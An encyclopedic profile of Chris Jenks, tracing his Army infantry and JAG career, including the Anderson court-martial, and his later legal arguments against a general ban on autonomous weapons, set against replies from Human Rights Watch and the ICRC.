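# Chris Jenks: from US Army judge advocate to law professor and writer on autonomous weapons

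## What did Chris Jenks do in the Army before he became a professor?

Chris Jenks is an American lawyer and former US Army officer who joined the SMU Dedman School of Law in Dallas in 2012. His main subject is the law of armed conflict (also called the law of war or international humanitarian law), the rules on how armed forces may fight and whom they must spare. In the debate on autonomous weapons, he is known mostly for "False Rubicons, Moral Panic & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs", a 2016 law review article that criticised the call to ban them. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and Jenks spoke at a meeting of experts there in April 2016.

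Jenks served in the US Army from 1992 to 2012. He spent the first six years as an infantry officer and about the last eleven as a judge advocate, an officer who serves as a lawyer in the Army's Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps.

Most of the public information about Jenks's Army years comes from Jenks himself. *MC Jenks CV* gives dates and duties for each post, and other biographies repeat much of it in nearly the same words. The Federalist Society's biography, *Christopher Jenks*, includes a notice that speakers usually supply such text and that the society does not edit it. People rarely get their own dates and job titles wrong, but claims about how much his work mattered are his own unless a court or a newspaper backs them up.

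### Infantry, then law school

Jenks graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 1992 and became an infantry officer. Over the next six years he served in Germany, Kuwait, Bosnia and Colorado, at one point responsible for up to 120 soldiers and more than $20 million of equipment. He led a rifle platoon and later held staff jobs in a battalion and a brigade. According to Texas Tech University's *Military Law Jenks Bio*, he went to Bosnia with the initial NATO peacekeeping force after the 1995 Dayton peace accords.

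The Army then paid for his law degree through its Funded Legal Education Program, which by Jenks's count gave fifteen scholarships across the whole service in the year he received one. He earned his J.D. at the University of Arizona in 2001. As a student, he handled thirty small criminal trials in Tucson City Court for the law school's prosecution clinic, as well as briefs and oral argument in five cases before a federal appeals court.

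### South Korea

His first legal post was in Uijongbu, near the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, as chief of international and operational law for an infantry division of more than 15,000 soldiers. His CV lists the post as 2001–2002, but the Federalist Society says he returned to the United States in 2003.

Much of the work involved the status of forces agreement between the United States and South Korea, a treaty that settles, among other things, which country may try a soldier stationed abroad. When South Korean police questioned an American soldier, or a South Korean court tried one, Jenks defended the soldier's rights under the treaty. This is narrower than defending the soldier against the charge, because the adviser is concerned only with whether the host country gives the accused what the treaty promises, regardless of guilt. Jenks describes the cases as high-profile and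 politically sensitive. He also advised American military police on how much force they could use against civil disturbances that he calls unprecedented.

### Fort Lewis and *United States v. Anderson*

From 2003 to 2004 Jenks worked at Fort Lewis, in Washington State, as the senior criminal prosecutor for six commands with more than 10,000 soldiers in total. By his own count, he prosecuted over 25 felony courts-martial. At that time the commander, rather than the prosecutor, decided whom to try, after a preliminary hearing and a recommendation from the officer who ran it. The prosecutor prepared and argued the case.

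The best-documented case of his career dates from this post. Ryan Anderson was a 26-year-old tank crewman in the Washington National Guard whose unit was preparing to go to Iraq. In October 2003 he began posting on a website called "Brave Muslims", and he was soon writing to a man he took for an extremist, asking whether someone "on the wrong side" might defect. His correspondent was Shannen Rossmiller of Conrad, Montana, an American civilian who hunted for terrorists online, and she reported him to the FBI. Judge Ryan (2010) described what followed in *U.S. v. Anderson*, her opinion for the highest US military appeals court. Federal agents and soldiers took over the correspondence, posing as al-Qaeda operatives, and met Anderson on 8 and 9 February 2004. At the second meeting he handed over computer disks with classified information on the weaknesses of Army vehicles, marked the vulnerable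 points of the Abrams tank on drawings, and explained how to force a crew out and kill them. *Guardsman Arrested for Attempting to Aid al Qaeda* (2004), from the military's news service DVIDS, reports that he was arrested on 12 February.

The Army brought five counts:

- attempting to give intelligence to the enemy (one count);
- attempting to communicate with the enemy (two counts);
- attempting to aid the enemy (one count);
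- wrongfully and dishonourably providing information to people he believed were terrorists (one count).

Newspapers summed up these charges as "attempted treason", though no count had that name. The maximum penalty was death, according to the account of the preliminary hearing on Fox News's site (2015).

Press reports of the trial name the prosecutor as Maj. Melvin Jenks, which fits the initials on the CV. According to HeraldNet's *Soldier's mental health disputed* (2004), his opening speech presented Anderson as a man who had used the internet to court al-Qaeda. The defence lawyer, Maj. Joseph Morse, did not dispute the meetings but argued that Anderson was a fantasist with a mental disorder who had walked into a government sting and never formed the intent to commit a crime. Mitchell (2004) reported for the Associated Press, in *Military jury convicts soldier of trying to help al-Qaida*,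 that Jenks called Anderson a traitor to the country, the Army and fellow soldiers at the end of the trial. Morse told the panel that it was as if his client's "good-idea filter is broken". Nine officers deliberated for about four and a half hours on 2 September 2004 and convicted Anderson on all five counts. Early the next day they sentenced him to life imprisonment with the possibility of parole, and a dishonourable discharge.

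The defence lost on the question of intent partly because of its own witnesses. Anderson's court-appointed psychologist diagnosed bipolar disorder, but testified that none of the conditions he found kept Anderson from telling role-playing from reality. Anderson later said in BuzzFeed News' *This Guardsman Says He Was Role-Playing* (2015) that a mental disorder had prevented him from stopping himself. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the trial was unfair because the judge had refused them a forensic psychologist and the prosecution had then called its own forensic psychiatrist. They also argued that the Army had split a single disclosure into several charges. The appeals court rejected both arguments in March 2010. Judge Ryan wrote that the prosecution's expert had mostly confirmed that the defence experts' views were plausible, so his testimony had not harmed Anderson.

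Jenks later described the case from the prosecution's side. Anderson had no security clearance, but much of what he told the agents was both correct and classified. His military lawyer, who did have a clearance, therefore could not discuss Anderson's own statements with him. In *Sentencing Complexities in National Security Cases*, Jenks (2015) explained that sentencing was also difficult because nothing had reached al-Qaeda, so the prosecution had to seek punishment based on what Anderson intended rather than on actual damage. The panel could impose anything from no punishment to death, and the military had no sentencing guidelines to narrow that range.

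Jenks's biographies call the Anderson prosecution the Army's first counterterrorism case. Newspaper reports of the trial do not use the phrase, and whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a counterterrorism case. Jenks's own article treats the prosecution of a soldier who killed fellow servicemembers in Kuwait in 2003 as a national security case, and those killings happened before Anderson wrote his first message. But the charges, the verdict and Jenks's part in the trial are on the public record.

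### Mosul

Later in 2004 Jenks went to Mosul, in northern Iraq, as chief legal adviser to a brigade of more than 4,000 soldiers equipped with Stryker armoured vehicles. He supervised one other lawyer and five paralegals. The city was violent at the time, and an Army volume of case histories by Matthews, Gott and colleagues has chapters on fighting there on 13 November and 29 December 2004. Jenks was still in Mosul in May 2005, when he sat on a panel about the ethics of medical care in war.

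Jenks's job included advising commanders on targeting. The brigade was fighting in a city of two million people, and its commanders could respond in an engagement with direct fire (rifles, machine guns and other weapons aimed at a target the shooter can see), artillery or aircraft. A legal adviser tells the commander whether the law of armed conflict allows an attack. This depends on whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the unit could take a practicable precaution, such as using a different weapon or attacking at a different time, to spare more civilians. The commander then chooses the weapon, decides whether to give the order, and answers for the decision. This is the part of Jenks's service record closest to the later argument over autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets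 without a person.

Asked in 2016 how he stood out, Jenks said that having been an infantry officer had made him "a much more effective legal advisor" (SMU, *Law Prof. Chris Jenks*). He gave no example, but a commander under fire might listen more readily to a lawyer who had once led a platoon, and that lawyer might better understand what soldiers can see and do in the moment.

The other part was rules of engagement, which are orders from a competent military authority on when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue to fight. According to The Cipher Brief, which draws on the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, these rules can be stricter than the law but never more permissive. For example, under the American rules in force in Iraq in autumn 2005, a few months after Jenks's election work, troops could not enter a mosque without permission from a senior regional commander,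 even in the middle of a firefight. The secretary of defense personally had to approve any planned strike that might cause more than thirty civilian casualties. The Washington Times (2008) published those details after a copy of the classified rules appeared on the web.

A brigade's lawyer has to turn restrictions like these into rules a nineteen-year-old soldier at a checkpoint can remember. In its report on its own part in the Iraq war, the Third Infantry Division attributed its success to thorough training and to cards that summarised the rules. Jenks wrote rules of engagement for the Iraqi election of January 2005 and briefed the force on them. He calls them "crucial to success" in the country's first free elections in over thirty years. It is entirely believable that he wrote them, since that was his job, but how much they contributed is his own estimate, which is hard for an outsider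 to test because such documents are usually classified.

Jenks also led investigations and prosecutions of soldiers in cases that involved crimes against civilians, abuse of detainees and fratricide (the killing of soldiers by their own side). He advised on more than $17 million of spending on schools, clinics and other reconstruction. He received the Bronze Star. He told SMU that he was proudest of his service in Mosul and had "no desire to repeat" the experience.

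### Lawsuits and the State Department

Back in the United States, Jenks earned a master's degree in law at the Army's law school in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2006, and moved to the division that defends the Army when people sue it. He began with 75 injury and death claims, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in total. He was the government's second lawyer at the trial of one of these, a medical malpractice case worth eight figures. By 2007 he was deputy chief of an office with thirty litigators and more than 900 open cases. Lawyers in this position have to agree on a legal position with the Defense and Justice Departments before anyone files it.

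Jenks next worked at the State Department, in 2008–2009. The Federalist Society and his CV both call him an "attorney adviser" there, but the CV lists the post under "Externships", next to a stint coordinating mediation for a local court in Virginia. The American Law Institute says he was "detailed" to the department's human rights and refugees section, meaning that the Army lent him, and an older version of Lawfare's *Chris Jenks* also mentions its political-military section. He finished a second master's degree, at Georgetown, in 2009, so the post was probably a placement of about a year alongside his studies. He joined the US mission to the United Nations and negotiated the wording of resolutions in the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social, humanitarian and cultural questions.

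### Chief of the International Law Branch

In his last military post, from 2009 to 2012, Jenks was chief of the International Law Branch at the Pentagon, in the Office of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's most senior lawyer. The branch advised the Judge Advocate General, the Army Staff and judge advocates around the world on international agreements, foreign courts, human rights and the law of war. Jenks also led a group of military lawyers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand working on the legal problems of fighting in a coalition, and he advised the office that provides American officers to serve as observers on UN missions.

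A large part of the job was foreign criminal jurisdiction. When an American soldier commits an offence in another country, both governments may have a claim to hold the trial. Under NATO's 1951 status of forces agreement, the soldier's own country has the first right to try offences committed on official duty and offences that harm only its own forces. The host country has the first right in most other cases, and either country may give way to the other. Who holds the trial can therefore depend on whether, for example, a soldier who hit a pedestrian was driving on duty. Jenks had first dealt with jurisdiction in Korea, where he worked on individual soldiers' cases. At the Pentagon, according to the Federalist Society, he oversaw the handling of foreign prosecutions of US service members generally.

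He also helped write the rules as the Defense Department's representative in status of forces talks with Poland. Poland had belonged to NATO since 1999, so the alliance's agreement already gave the two sides a starting point. A separate agreement between two governments covers details that the NATO agreement leaves open, including how officials will handle jurisdiction day to day. The department's lawyer in such talks has to consider both the soldier whom local police may one day detain and what the host country's parliament will accept. Jenks's biographies record that he took part, but not which points he argued or won.

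In 2009 Jenks published an article on drones. In the title of a 2010 article, he called the criminal jurisdiction in the US agreement with Iraq "illusory". He and a co-author also published an article that year on Italy's prosecution of Americans over the seizure of a terror suspect. He travelled as branch chief too, and he lists courses on military justice and the law of armed conflict for soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Yemen and Albania.

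Jenks retired as a lieutenant colonel and moved to Dallas in 2012. Reporters soon began calling him about issues he had handled at the Pentagon, including the trial of a sailor in Japan and the terms on which American troops might stay in Afghanistan. Years later he returned to the JAG Corps as a civilian adviser on the law of war.

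## How did he come to write about autonomous weapons?

Jenks came to autonomous weapons through drones, while teaching mostly other subjects. At SMU he has taught criminal law, evidence and the law of armed conflict, and for years he directed the criminal clinic, where students learn by working on real cases. He was still an assistant professor in 2015, and SMU now lists him as an affiliate research professor.

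He has co-written two textbooks with Geoffrey Corn, a law professor who also wrote several articles with him about targeting and terrorism. *The Law of Armed Conflict: An Operational Perspective* reached its second edition in 2019. *Criminal Law: Concepts, Crimes, and Defenses*, with Kenneth Williams as third author, followed in 2022. Criminal law also mattered for his work on weapons, because his first research question was who commits a crime when a machine kills the wrong people.

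### From drones to autonomy, 2009–2014

Jenks was still in the Army when he published "Law from Above" in the *North Dakota Law Review* in 2009. American drones were then firing missiles at al-Qaeda and Taliban targets in north-west Pakistan, which some people called killing the enemy and others called murder. Jenks argued that the two camps were talking past each other because one applied the law of armed conflict and the other human rights law. The law of armed conflict allows a soldier to kill an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment, whereas human rights law allows the state to kill only when it has no other way to stop a threat to life.

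Jenks asked separately whether the United States could use force in Pakistan at all and whether it conducted the strikes lawfully. The rules that apply depend on how one classifies the fighting and whether Pakistan had consented. He concluded that the strikes were lawful in any case. He also expected drones to spread, because more than forty countries and Hezbollah already used them.

Invitations followed the article, perhaps because of it. According to the CV on SMU's website, in March 2011 he spoke on drones at the annual meeting of the American Society of International Law, on a panel with Nils Melzer, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. In July he briefed foreign policy staff from the Senate and the House at the Capitol.

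These years probably explain a claim in Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, a 2017 article based largely on an interview with Jenks, that he spent years researching drones for the Pentagon before he became an academic. His CV lists no such post, but it shows that he wrote and lectured on drones as a military lawyer and was chief of the International Law Branch from 2009. The article also attributes to Jenks the view that drones already meet the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon. That is hard to reconcile with a 2015 lecture in which he set remotely controlled drones aside at the start, according to an audience member's notes, *Killer Robots and the Laws of War* (2015). The claim about the Pentagon may be another simplification.

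Autonomous weapons first appear on Jenks's CV in May 2013, in an entry for a seminar that US Pacific Command held in Bangkok. The session covered "Targeted Strikes and Autonomous Weapon Systems", but Jenks spoke about targeted killings by unmanned systems, a subject he already knew. By then, Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty against them, had just started. Jenks seems to have taken up the subject after others had made it prominent.

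He had a position on it within weeks. On 1 July 2013, the Russian news site Lenta.ru ran an interview with him under a headline about Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, was calling for a moratorium (a suspension that states can later lift) on "lethal autonomous robotics". In SMU's English account of the interview, *Skynet is already here*, Jenks called an outright ban "unrealistic, belated and short-sighted" but said he was not advocating the use of such weapons.

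His main point was that defensive systems of this kind had existed for over twenty years and had already killed people by mistake. He cited the American Patriot missile and a South African "robot cannon" that malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers. He used those deaths to argue that a ban would come late, and compared them with killings by people, citing a remark by Ben Wittes of the Brookings Institution that people had carried out the killing in Rwanda and Cambodia without robots. He thought machines might one day tell fighters from civilians more accurately than soldiers do. Some weapons worried him less than others, such as an autonomous system for attacking submarines, which would put few civilians at risk because civilians rarely travel in submarines.

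More than a year later, in October 2014, he gave his own first talk with autonomous weapons in the title, "Asymmetric or the New Normal? Autonomous Weapon Systems & The Next Arms Race", at a Texas A&M law review symposium. In between he had spoken mostly about drones, detention and the intelligence behind lethal strikes. In May 2014 he addressed the law school's executive board on "Drones and the Future of Legal Education".

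Jenks later told Inverse that the campaign had begun in "post-drone angst", among groups that disliked how the drone debate had turned out. This is an opponent's guess at their motives. Jenks had also taken part in the drone debate, and he moved on to autonomous weapons at about the same time as they did.

### What the law is and what critics want it to be

In the drone years Jenks often complained that critics of American targeting presented the law they wanted as the law that already existed. In February 2013 Ryan Goodman, a law professor, argued that the law of armed conflict sometimes requires soldiers to try to capture an enemy fighter instead of killing him. Jenks and three co-authors replied in *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013), under the heading "A Dangerous Conflation of Law and Policy". A commander may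 have good reasons to prefer capture, such as the intelligence a prisoner can provide, without any legal duty to attempt it.

In *What the Critics of the "Lesser Evil" Rule (Still) Get Wrong*, Goodman quoted the four as writing that his claims could not survive "even a cursory review" of the sources, and he replied that his position had not changed. The four published a rejoinder in March and a full article against any "least harmful means" rule later that year.

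Jenks made the same distinction in October 2013, when Amnesty International published a report on American drone strikes in Pakistan. He debated it online with Naureen Shah, whom he had invited to Dallas that April for a panel on drones. His contribution, *Amnesty International's Drone Strike Report*, refers in its subtitle to *lex lata* and *lex ferenda*, the lawyers' terms for the law as it stands and the law as someone thinks it should be. He began by conceding that people were understandably frustrated at not having the information they needed for a conclusive answer.

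His later criticism of the killer robots campaign only partly resembles this complaint. The campaign openly asks for a new treaty, so no one can accuse it of presenting a wish as existing law. He objected in 2016 that it could not specify which existing weapons its ban would cover. But he still dealt with the legal question first and on its own. In a 2015 interview in the ICRC's *Australia*, he called the legal questions about autonomous weapons "relatively straight forward" and the ethical and moral ones "far broader".

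He defended the military against some criticism but also urged more openness about its conduct. At a conference in November 2012 he argued that the United States should report what happens to service members who break the laws of war. In February 2014 he criticized what he called a "flawed critique" by the journalists Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald of strikes based on intercepted communications. In May he called on the Defense Department to release its investigations of civilian casualties automatically, and in June he repeated the demand for Al Jazeera America under the headline "US Military Should Publish All Investigations of Civilian Deaths".

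Jenks was proposing what the Pentagon ought to do, so he was willing to argue for policy as long as he identified it as such. The proposals also fit his concession to Amnesty, because someone who believes most strikes are lawful has good reason to want the evidence published. The military, however, would have to accept that some files might prove him wrong.

### Melbourne

Jenks had ties to Melbourne before he became interested in autonomous weapons. He first spoke at Melbourne Law School in March 2010, on how human rights law relates to the law of armed conflict. He also led a round table that included Tim McCormack, a professor of the subject there. He returned that October with a paper on American war crimes in Sicily in 1943. In December 2011 he briefed former prime minister Malcolm Fraser in Melbourne on a new American law about military detention.

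In February 2015 he began six months of research there on a Fulbright grant, studying how new technology affects accountability in war. His host was the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law, run jointly by the law school and the Australian defence department, where he worked with McCormack and Bruce Oswald. He told SMU that it was "the best place in the world to study the subject". He explained that lawyers have a framework for deciding whether anyone is criminally liable when an ordinary air strike kills civilians. With an autonomous strike or a cyber attack, the person to blame might be the commander, the software designer, or a civilian programmer who entered a wrong line of code two years earlier.

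A later biography on the ICRC's blog describes the grant as one "to research autonomous weapons", which is narrower than the project he announced.

By June he treated the question as much easier. "I think we're making this question harder than it needs to be," he told the ICRC. Lawyers would start with the commander who ordered the attack, as they do with artillery, and ask whether it was reasonable to use that weapon in those circumstances. He admitted that nobody yet knew what "reasonable" would come to mean. He may have changed his mind after four months of research, but people also tend to make a problem sound as open as possible in a grant announcement. Starting with the commander does not settle whether a programmer is responsible for a mistake that the commander might have had no way to discover.

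Jenks kept his connection to Melbourne after the grant ended. In 2015 he became a professorial fellow of a research group there, the Program on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technology, and at one of its symposia in May 2017 he spoke about how to review weapons that learn. SMU also lists him as a doctoral candidate at Melbourne's law school.

### From "Crossing the Rubicon" to "Moral Panic"

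During the Fulbright year he gave a series of talks on autonomous weapons, with changing titles:

| Date (2015) | Place | Title on the CV |
|---|---|---|
| February | Canberra, to defence and foreign affairs officials | "Crossing the Rubicon: The Path to Increasingly Autonomous Weapons" |
| June | Australian National University, Canberra | The same |
| July | Melbourne Law School | "False Rubicons, Moral Panic & Human Placebos: the Path to Increasingly Autonomous Weapon System" |
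| July | Wellington, New Zealand | "The human as placebo and the path to offensive autonomous weapons" |
| October | SMU | "Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes: Critiquing the Call for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons" |
| November | London and Oxford | "Moral Panic & Conceptual Paradoxes: The Debate Over Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" |

For Jenks in June, crossing the Rubicon meant moving irreversibly from defensive autonomous weapons, which armed forces had used for decades, to offensive ones. The abstract, which a local blog reproduced in *Autonomous Weapons in Canberra* (2015), contains a forecast of how this would happen. Cheap commercial drones would make it practical to defend a place with a swarm of autonomous machines. Human pilots could not keep up with such a swarm, so the best way to attack it would be with another swarm. States would therefore adopt offensive autonomous weapons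 through an ordinary contest between measure and countermeasure, without any advance in artificial intelligence.

According to *Killer Robots and the Laws of War*, Jenks also discussed in the lecture the Phalanx gun on Australian warships, which can fire at incoming missiles in an autonomous mode. A sailor can stop it but may not have time, and may make a worse decision than the machine. The "human placebo" of the July titles is probably this sailor, whose presence reassures people but has little effect. Another listener recalled in The Strategist's *Killer robots?* (2015) that Jenks had called people tremendously poor predictors of technology, a caution that also applies to his own forecast.

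A month later, Jenks was calling the Rubicons "false" in his titles. He had already told the ICRC after the Canberra lecture that autonomy is a spectrum and that the change was "more evolutionary than revolutionary". A spectrum has no obvious line to cross, so the old title fit his argument poorly. The new titles also shifted attention from what armed forces would do next to what was wrong with the campaign.

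He had opposed a ban since 2013, so the change of title does not mean that he turned against one in the middle of 2015. Even in the June abstract, he claimed that autonomous weapons were "already here" and called the term "killer robots" hyperbole. He also stood by the forecast. In May 2016 he gave a talk in Arizona, again about "the Path to Offensive Autonomous Weapons", and in 2017 he published an article called "The Gathering Swarm".

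In 2013 Jenks objected to an outright ban but proposed no alternative. By November 2015, in the abstract for the University of Oxford's *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, he suggested narrowing the ban to weapons used mainly against people. The next year, *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* proposed a moratorium on those weapons instead. The idea drew on his earlier remark about submarines and his prediction to the ICRC that offensive systems would fight other machines, deep under water or at high altitude, and would not be "hunting humans". If he was right, states would give up little by agreeing to his proposal.

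## What does he argue about a ban, and what do its supporters reply?

Jenks's case against a general ban starts from weapons that armed forces already own. In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016), he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The real concern about autonomous weapons is their critical functions, the selecting and attacking of targets.
2. More than thirty countries have used weapons that perform these functions without further human intervention, the first of them in 1980.
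3. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cannot specify which of these weapons its ban would cover.
4. The campaign has instead warned of killer robots in an indefinite future, and so caused a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat. The alarm got states talking in Geneva, but the talks have stagnated.

He concluded that a general ban was misconceived and proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons designed primarily to kill people, which are the weapons that most alarm the campaign. He objects to a rule that might also take away a ship's defence against missiles.

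He is right that such systems exist. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, covers the Phalanx gun, the Patriot missile system, devices that protect tanks from incoming fire, and robotic sentry guns. The dispute is over whether to call them autonomous. Jenks does, because they can fire without further human intervention. Supporters of a ban mostly reserve the word for weapons that are more advanced or under less human control, so they do not accept the weapons of 1980 as a precedent.

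### Patriot

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and software track and classify flying objects. The crew can approve each launch or leave it in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless they stop it. Jenks told Inverse that automated defences like this fit the working definition of an autonomous weapon.

The two Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns Jenks cited both happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though in the 2013 interview he placed them in different Gulf wars. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

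The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. But the Patriot crew made the decision to launch. They had about a minute and had been trained to trust the system.

This makes the Tornado case an awkward example of a weapon attacking without human intervention. It fits Jenks's idea of the "human placebo" better, because people were present and approved the launch but did not catch the machine's mistake. The campaign can also use the case, because its members ask for *meaningful* human control, and a crew with a minute to accept or reject a wrong label hardly has that.

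The other accident he cited in 2013 supports his argument less. In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise, and the country's defence force blamed a mechanical failure. A gun that swings out of control and keeps firing has not selected anyone as a target, so the accident does not show that autonomous weapons already existed, though it is a reason to be careful with automated guns.

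Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, told Inverse that Patriot systems were "absolutely not" within the scope of the proposed ban. She stressed that the ban was preemptive and that governments would decide the definitions. Her answer about Patriot was clear, but Jenks wanted to know what rule would exclude Patriot but cover a future weapon that does the same thing, and Wareham left that to the negotiators.

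### Does a ban need a definition first?

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) comes closer to a rule for distinguishing automatic weapons from fully autonomous ones. It appeared within weeks of Jenks's article and responds to sixteen objections to a ban, without naming Jenks in the main text. On missile defence, it argues that automatic systems could stop threats as effectively as fully autonomous ones, and more predictably. An automatic weapon carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, whereas a fully autonomous one would make complex decisions in less structured surroundings.

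Jenks doubts that anyone can say where a ban on autonomous weapons should begin, because he sees autonomy as a spectrum. Human Rights Watch conceded that automation and autonomy are ends of the same spectrum. The Patriot's shootdown of a Tornado is also a problem for a rule based on how structured a weapon's environment is. The sky near the Kuwaiti border was full of returning aircraft and less orderly than Patriot's designers had assumed.

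The organisation also replied that states can decide later exactly which weapons to ban. Negotiators of the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers settled the goals and obligations before the final definitions. The cluster munitions talks began with a promise to prohibit those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and states agreed which weapons that meant only at the end. The treaty does not ban some weapons with a few large submunitions that each find a single target. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly exempt missile defences.

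I think this answers the complaint that the campaign had no list of weapons in 2016, since earlier campaigns had none at that stage either. The precedents help less with a deeper disagreement about whether the weapons exist yet. Delegates discussing landmines knew that landmines existed, but in Geneva in April 2016, sixteen states, including the United States, Russia, Israel and Britain, said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, according to *Report on Activities*, the campaign's record of the meeting (Wareham, 2016).

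Jenks spoke there on 12 April. The programme from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2016), lists him on a panel about a working definition, with "critical functions", "autonomy" and "predictability" as its themes. He told the delegates to focus on critical functions and called attempts to quantify levels of autonomy "unhelpful". He also asked what worried them about a weapon apart from its selecting and engaging targets, and whether they minded if it refuelled, navigated or repaired itself.

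He argued, and repeated in a later chapter, that "full autonomy" is a distraction. A gun bolted to the ground might select human targets by itself but do nothing else on its own, so delegates who wait for a machine that does everything alone may never discuss it.

Jenks and the campaign were close on this point. Human Rights Watch also saw agreement forming around the loss of human control over selecting and engaging targets. Britain, however, described a fully autonomous weapon as one that understands a commander's intent, and wanted existing "highly automated" weapons kept out of the discussion. Its delegates said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". A state could agree to a ban under such a demanding definition without giving up any weapons it already had.

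Britain later criticised the focus on critical functions for a different reason. In a 2019 statement quoted by Jensen (2020) in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, it argued that looking only at those functions would probably not ensure human control, which comes from many safeguards, from a weapon's development through to its use. This is a fair objection to Jenks as well, because the training of the Patriot crews was part of what went wrong in 2003, and a rule about who selects the target would not have fixed that.

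Jenks suspected that some governments welcomed the confusion. He told Inverse about "willful confusion" among states that care more about appearing to reach an agreement than about reaching one. He was accusing governments, not the campaign. His suspicion finds some support in the meeting, where China, India and Russia all declined to offer a definition and India called other states' definitions "self-serving".

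Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin from a disarmament group on the campaign's side, also complained that some states seemed to want to define autonomous weapons away while pursuing the technology. But its editors thought that everyone already had a clear picture of what such a weapon would be, and that the arguments over definitions were about "politics and power". Jenks, by contrast, thought a more focused definition would make it harder for a state to stay out of a treaty without revealing its intentions. Both could be right, since a government that wants delay can either keep the definition vague or endlessly seek a precise one.

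### Moral panic or public conscience

"Moral panic" is the most provocative part of Jenks's argument, because Human Rights Watch treats public alarm as evidence in favour of a ban. The group relies on the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of armed conflict that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

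Human Rights Watch used surveys to find out what the public conscience dictates. In a 2015 international survey, 56 percent of respondents opposed developing and using autonomous weapons, and 67 percent wanted an international ban. The survey is weak evidence about world opinion because it had only 1,002 respondents from 54 countries, fewer than twenty per country on average. More strikingly, in a 2013 survey of Americans, 68 percent of those with a view opposed the move towards such weapons, and opposition among active-duty military personnel was 73 percent. Soldiers may worry too much about them, but their opposition is harder to attribute to ignorance of war.

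However, a survey cannot show whether the alarm is proportionate, because that depends on the dangers. We can learn little from Phalanx about the dangers that worry the campaign most, since a gun that shoots at incoming missiles does not have to recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who sat on Jenks's panel, pressed this point. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), Suchman argued that programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could turn into a recognition algorithm. The law does not supply one, because it essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and many fighters wear no uniform. Suchman also judged that artificial intelligence had made no progress towards the situational awareness that soldiers need. That judgement is now dated, because AI has advanced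 enormously in ten years, but the legal argument still holds because soldiers still have to work out from context who is a civilian.

Jenks had told the ICRC in 2015 that a commander's responsibility depends on whether the use of the weapon was reasonable. Human Rights Watch also disagreed with this test, arguing that a commander who could not foresee a machine's unlawful attack would usually escape criminal liability. The law punishes superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime, but a machine has no criminal intent and so commits no crime in that sense. Jenks's test works well for a commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a town, but less well when the commander did everything reasonable and the weapon still killed the wrong people. In that case perhaps nobody is guilty, which is also true of some accidents with ordinary weapons.

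### The moratorium

Jenks's alternative, a moratorium on weapons designed primarily to kill people, avoids much of the trouble over existing systems. It would not cover Phalanx and Patriot, which are designed to stop missiles and aircraft. It might cover some of the sentry guns in SIPRI's survey, if they can fire without an operator's approval. He still needs a definition, but states would have less to lose by accepting it.

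The word "primarily" is the weakest part of the proposal. An army could build a system to destroy vehicles and later use it against people, perhaps after changing only the software. Human Rights Watch raised this kind of problem against every partial limit. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target alone in a desert, but armies later used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Once a weapon is in the arsenal, commanders will be tempted to use it elsewhere. A total ban is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to check whether each use was permitted.

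Wareham, too, told Inverse that partial bans could be a distraction, "rabbit holes" that negotiators never come out of. According to the article, Jenks agreed, which is odd because he had just proposed a partial moratorium. A moratorium was not an obvious compromise for governments either. At the April 2016 meeting, the Netherlands opposed deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control but said it could not support a moratorium.

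The International Committee of the Red Cross later came closer to Jenks's position than the campaign or most governments had. In May 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that apply force against people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It also recommended limits on the rest, including on their targets and on where and for how long they operate. Autonomous missile defences could remain lawful under those limits.

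Jenks and the ICRC both treat a machine attacking people as a different problem from a machine attacking objects, but the ICRC asks for much more. It wants a lasting prohibition rather than a moratorium. The prohibition would cover weapons that armies use against people as well as those designed for that purpose, while Jenks's moratorium would cover only weapons designed primarily for it. The ICRC would also regulate systems that his moratorium does not cover.

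Despite the resemblance, the ICRC may not have taken the idea from Jenks. Suchman had also limited her definition to human targets in 2016, and excluded defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device. She counted occupied vehicles and buildings as human targets, so her position is stricter than his.

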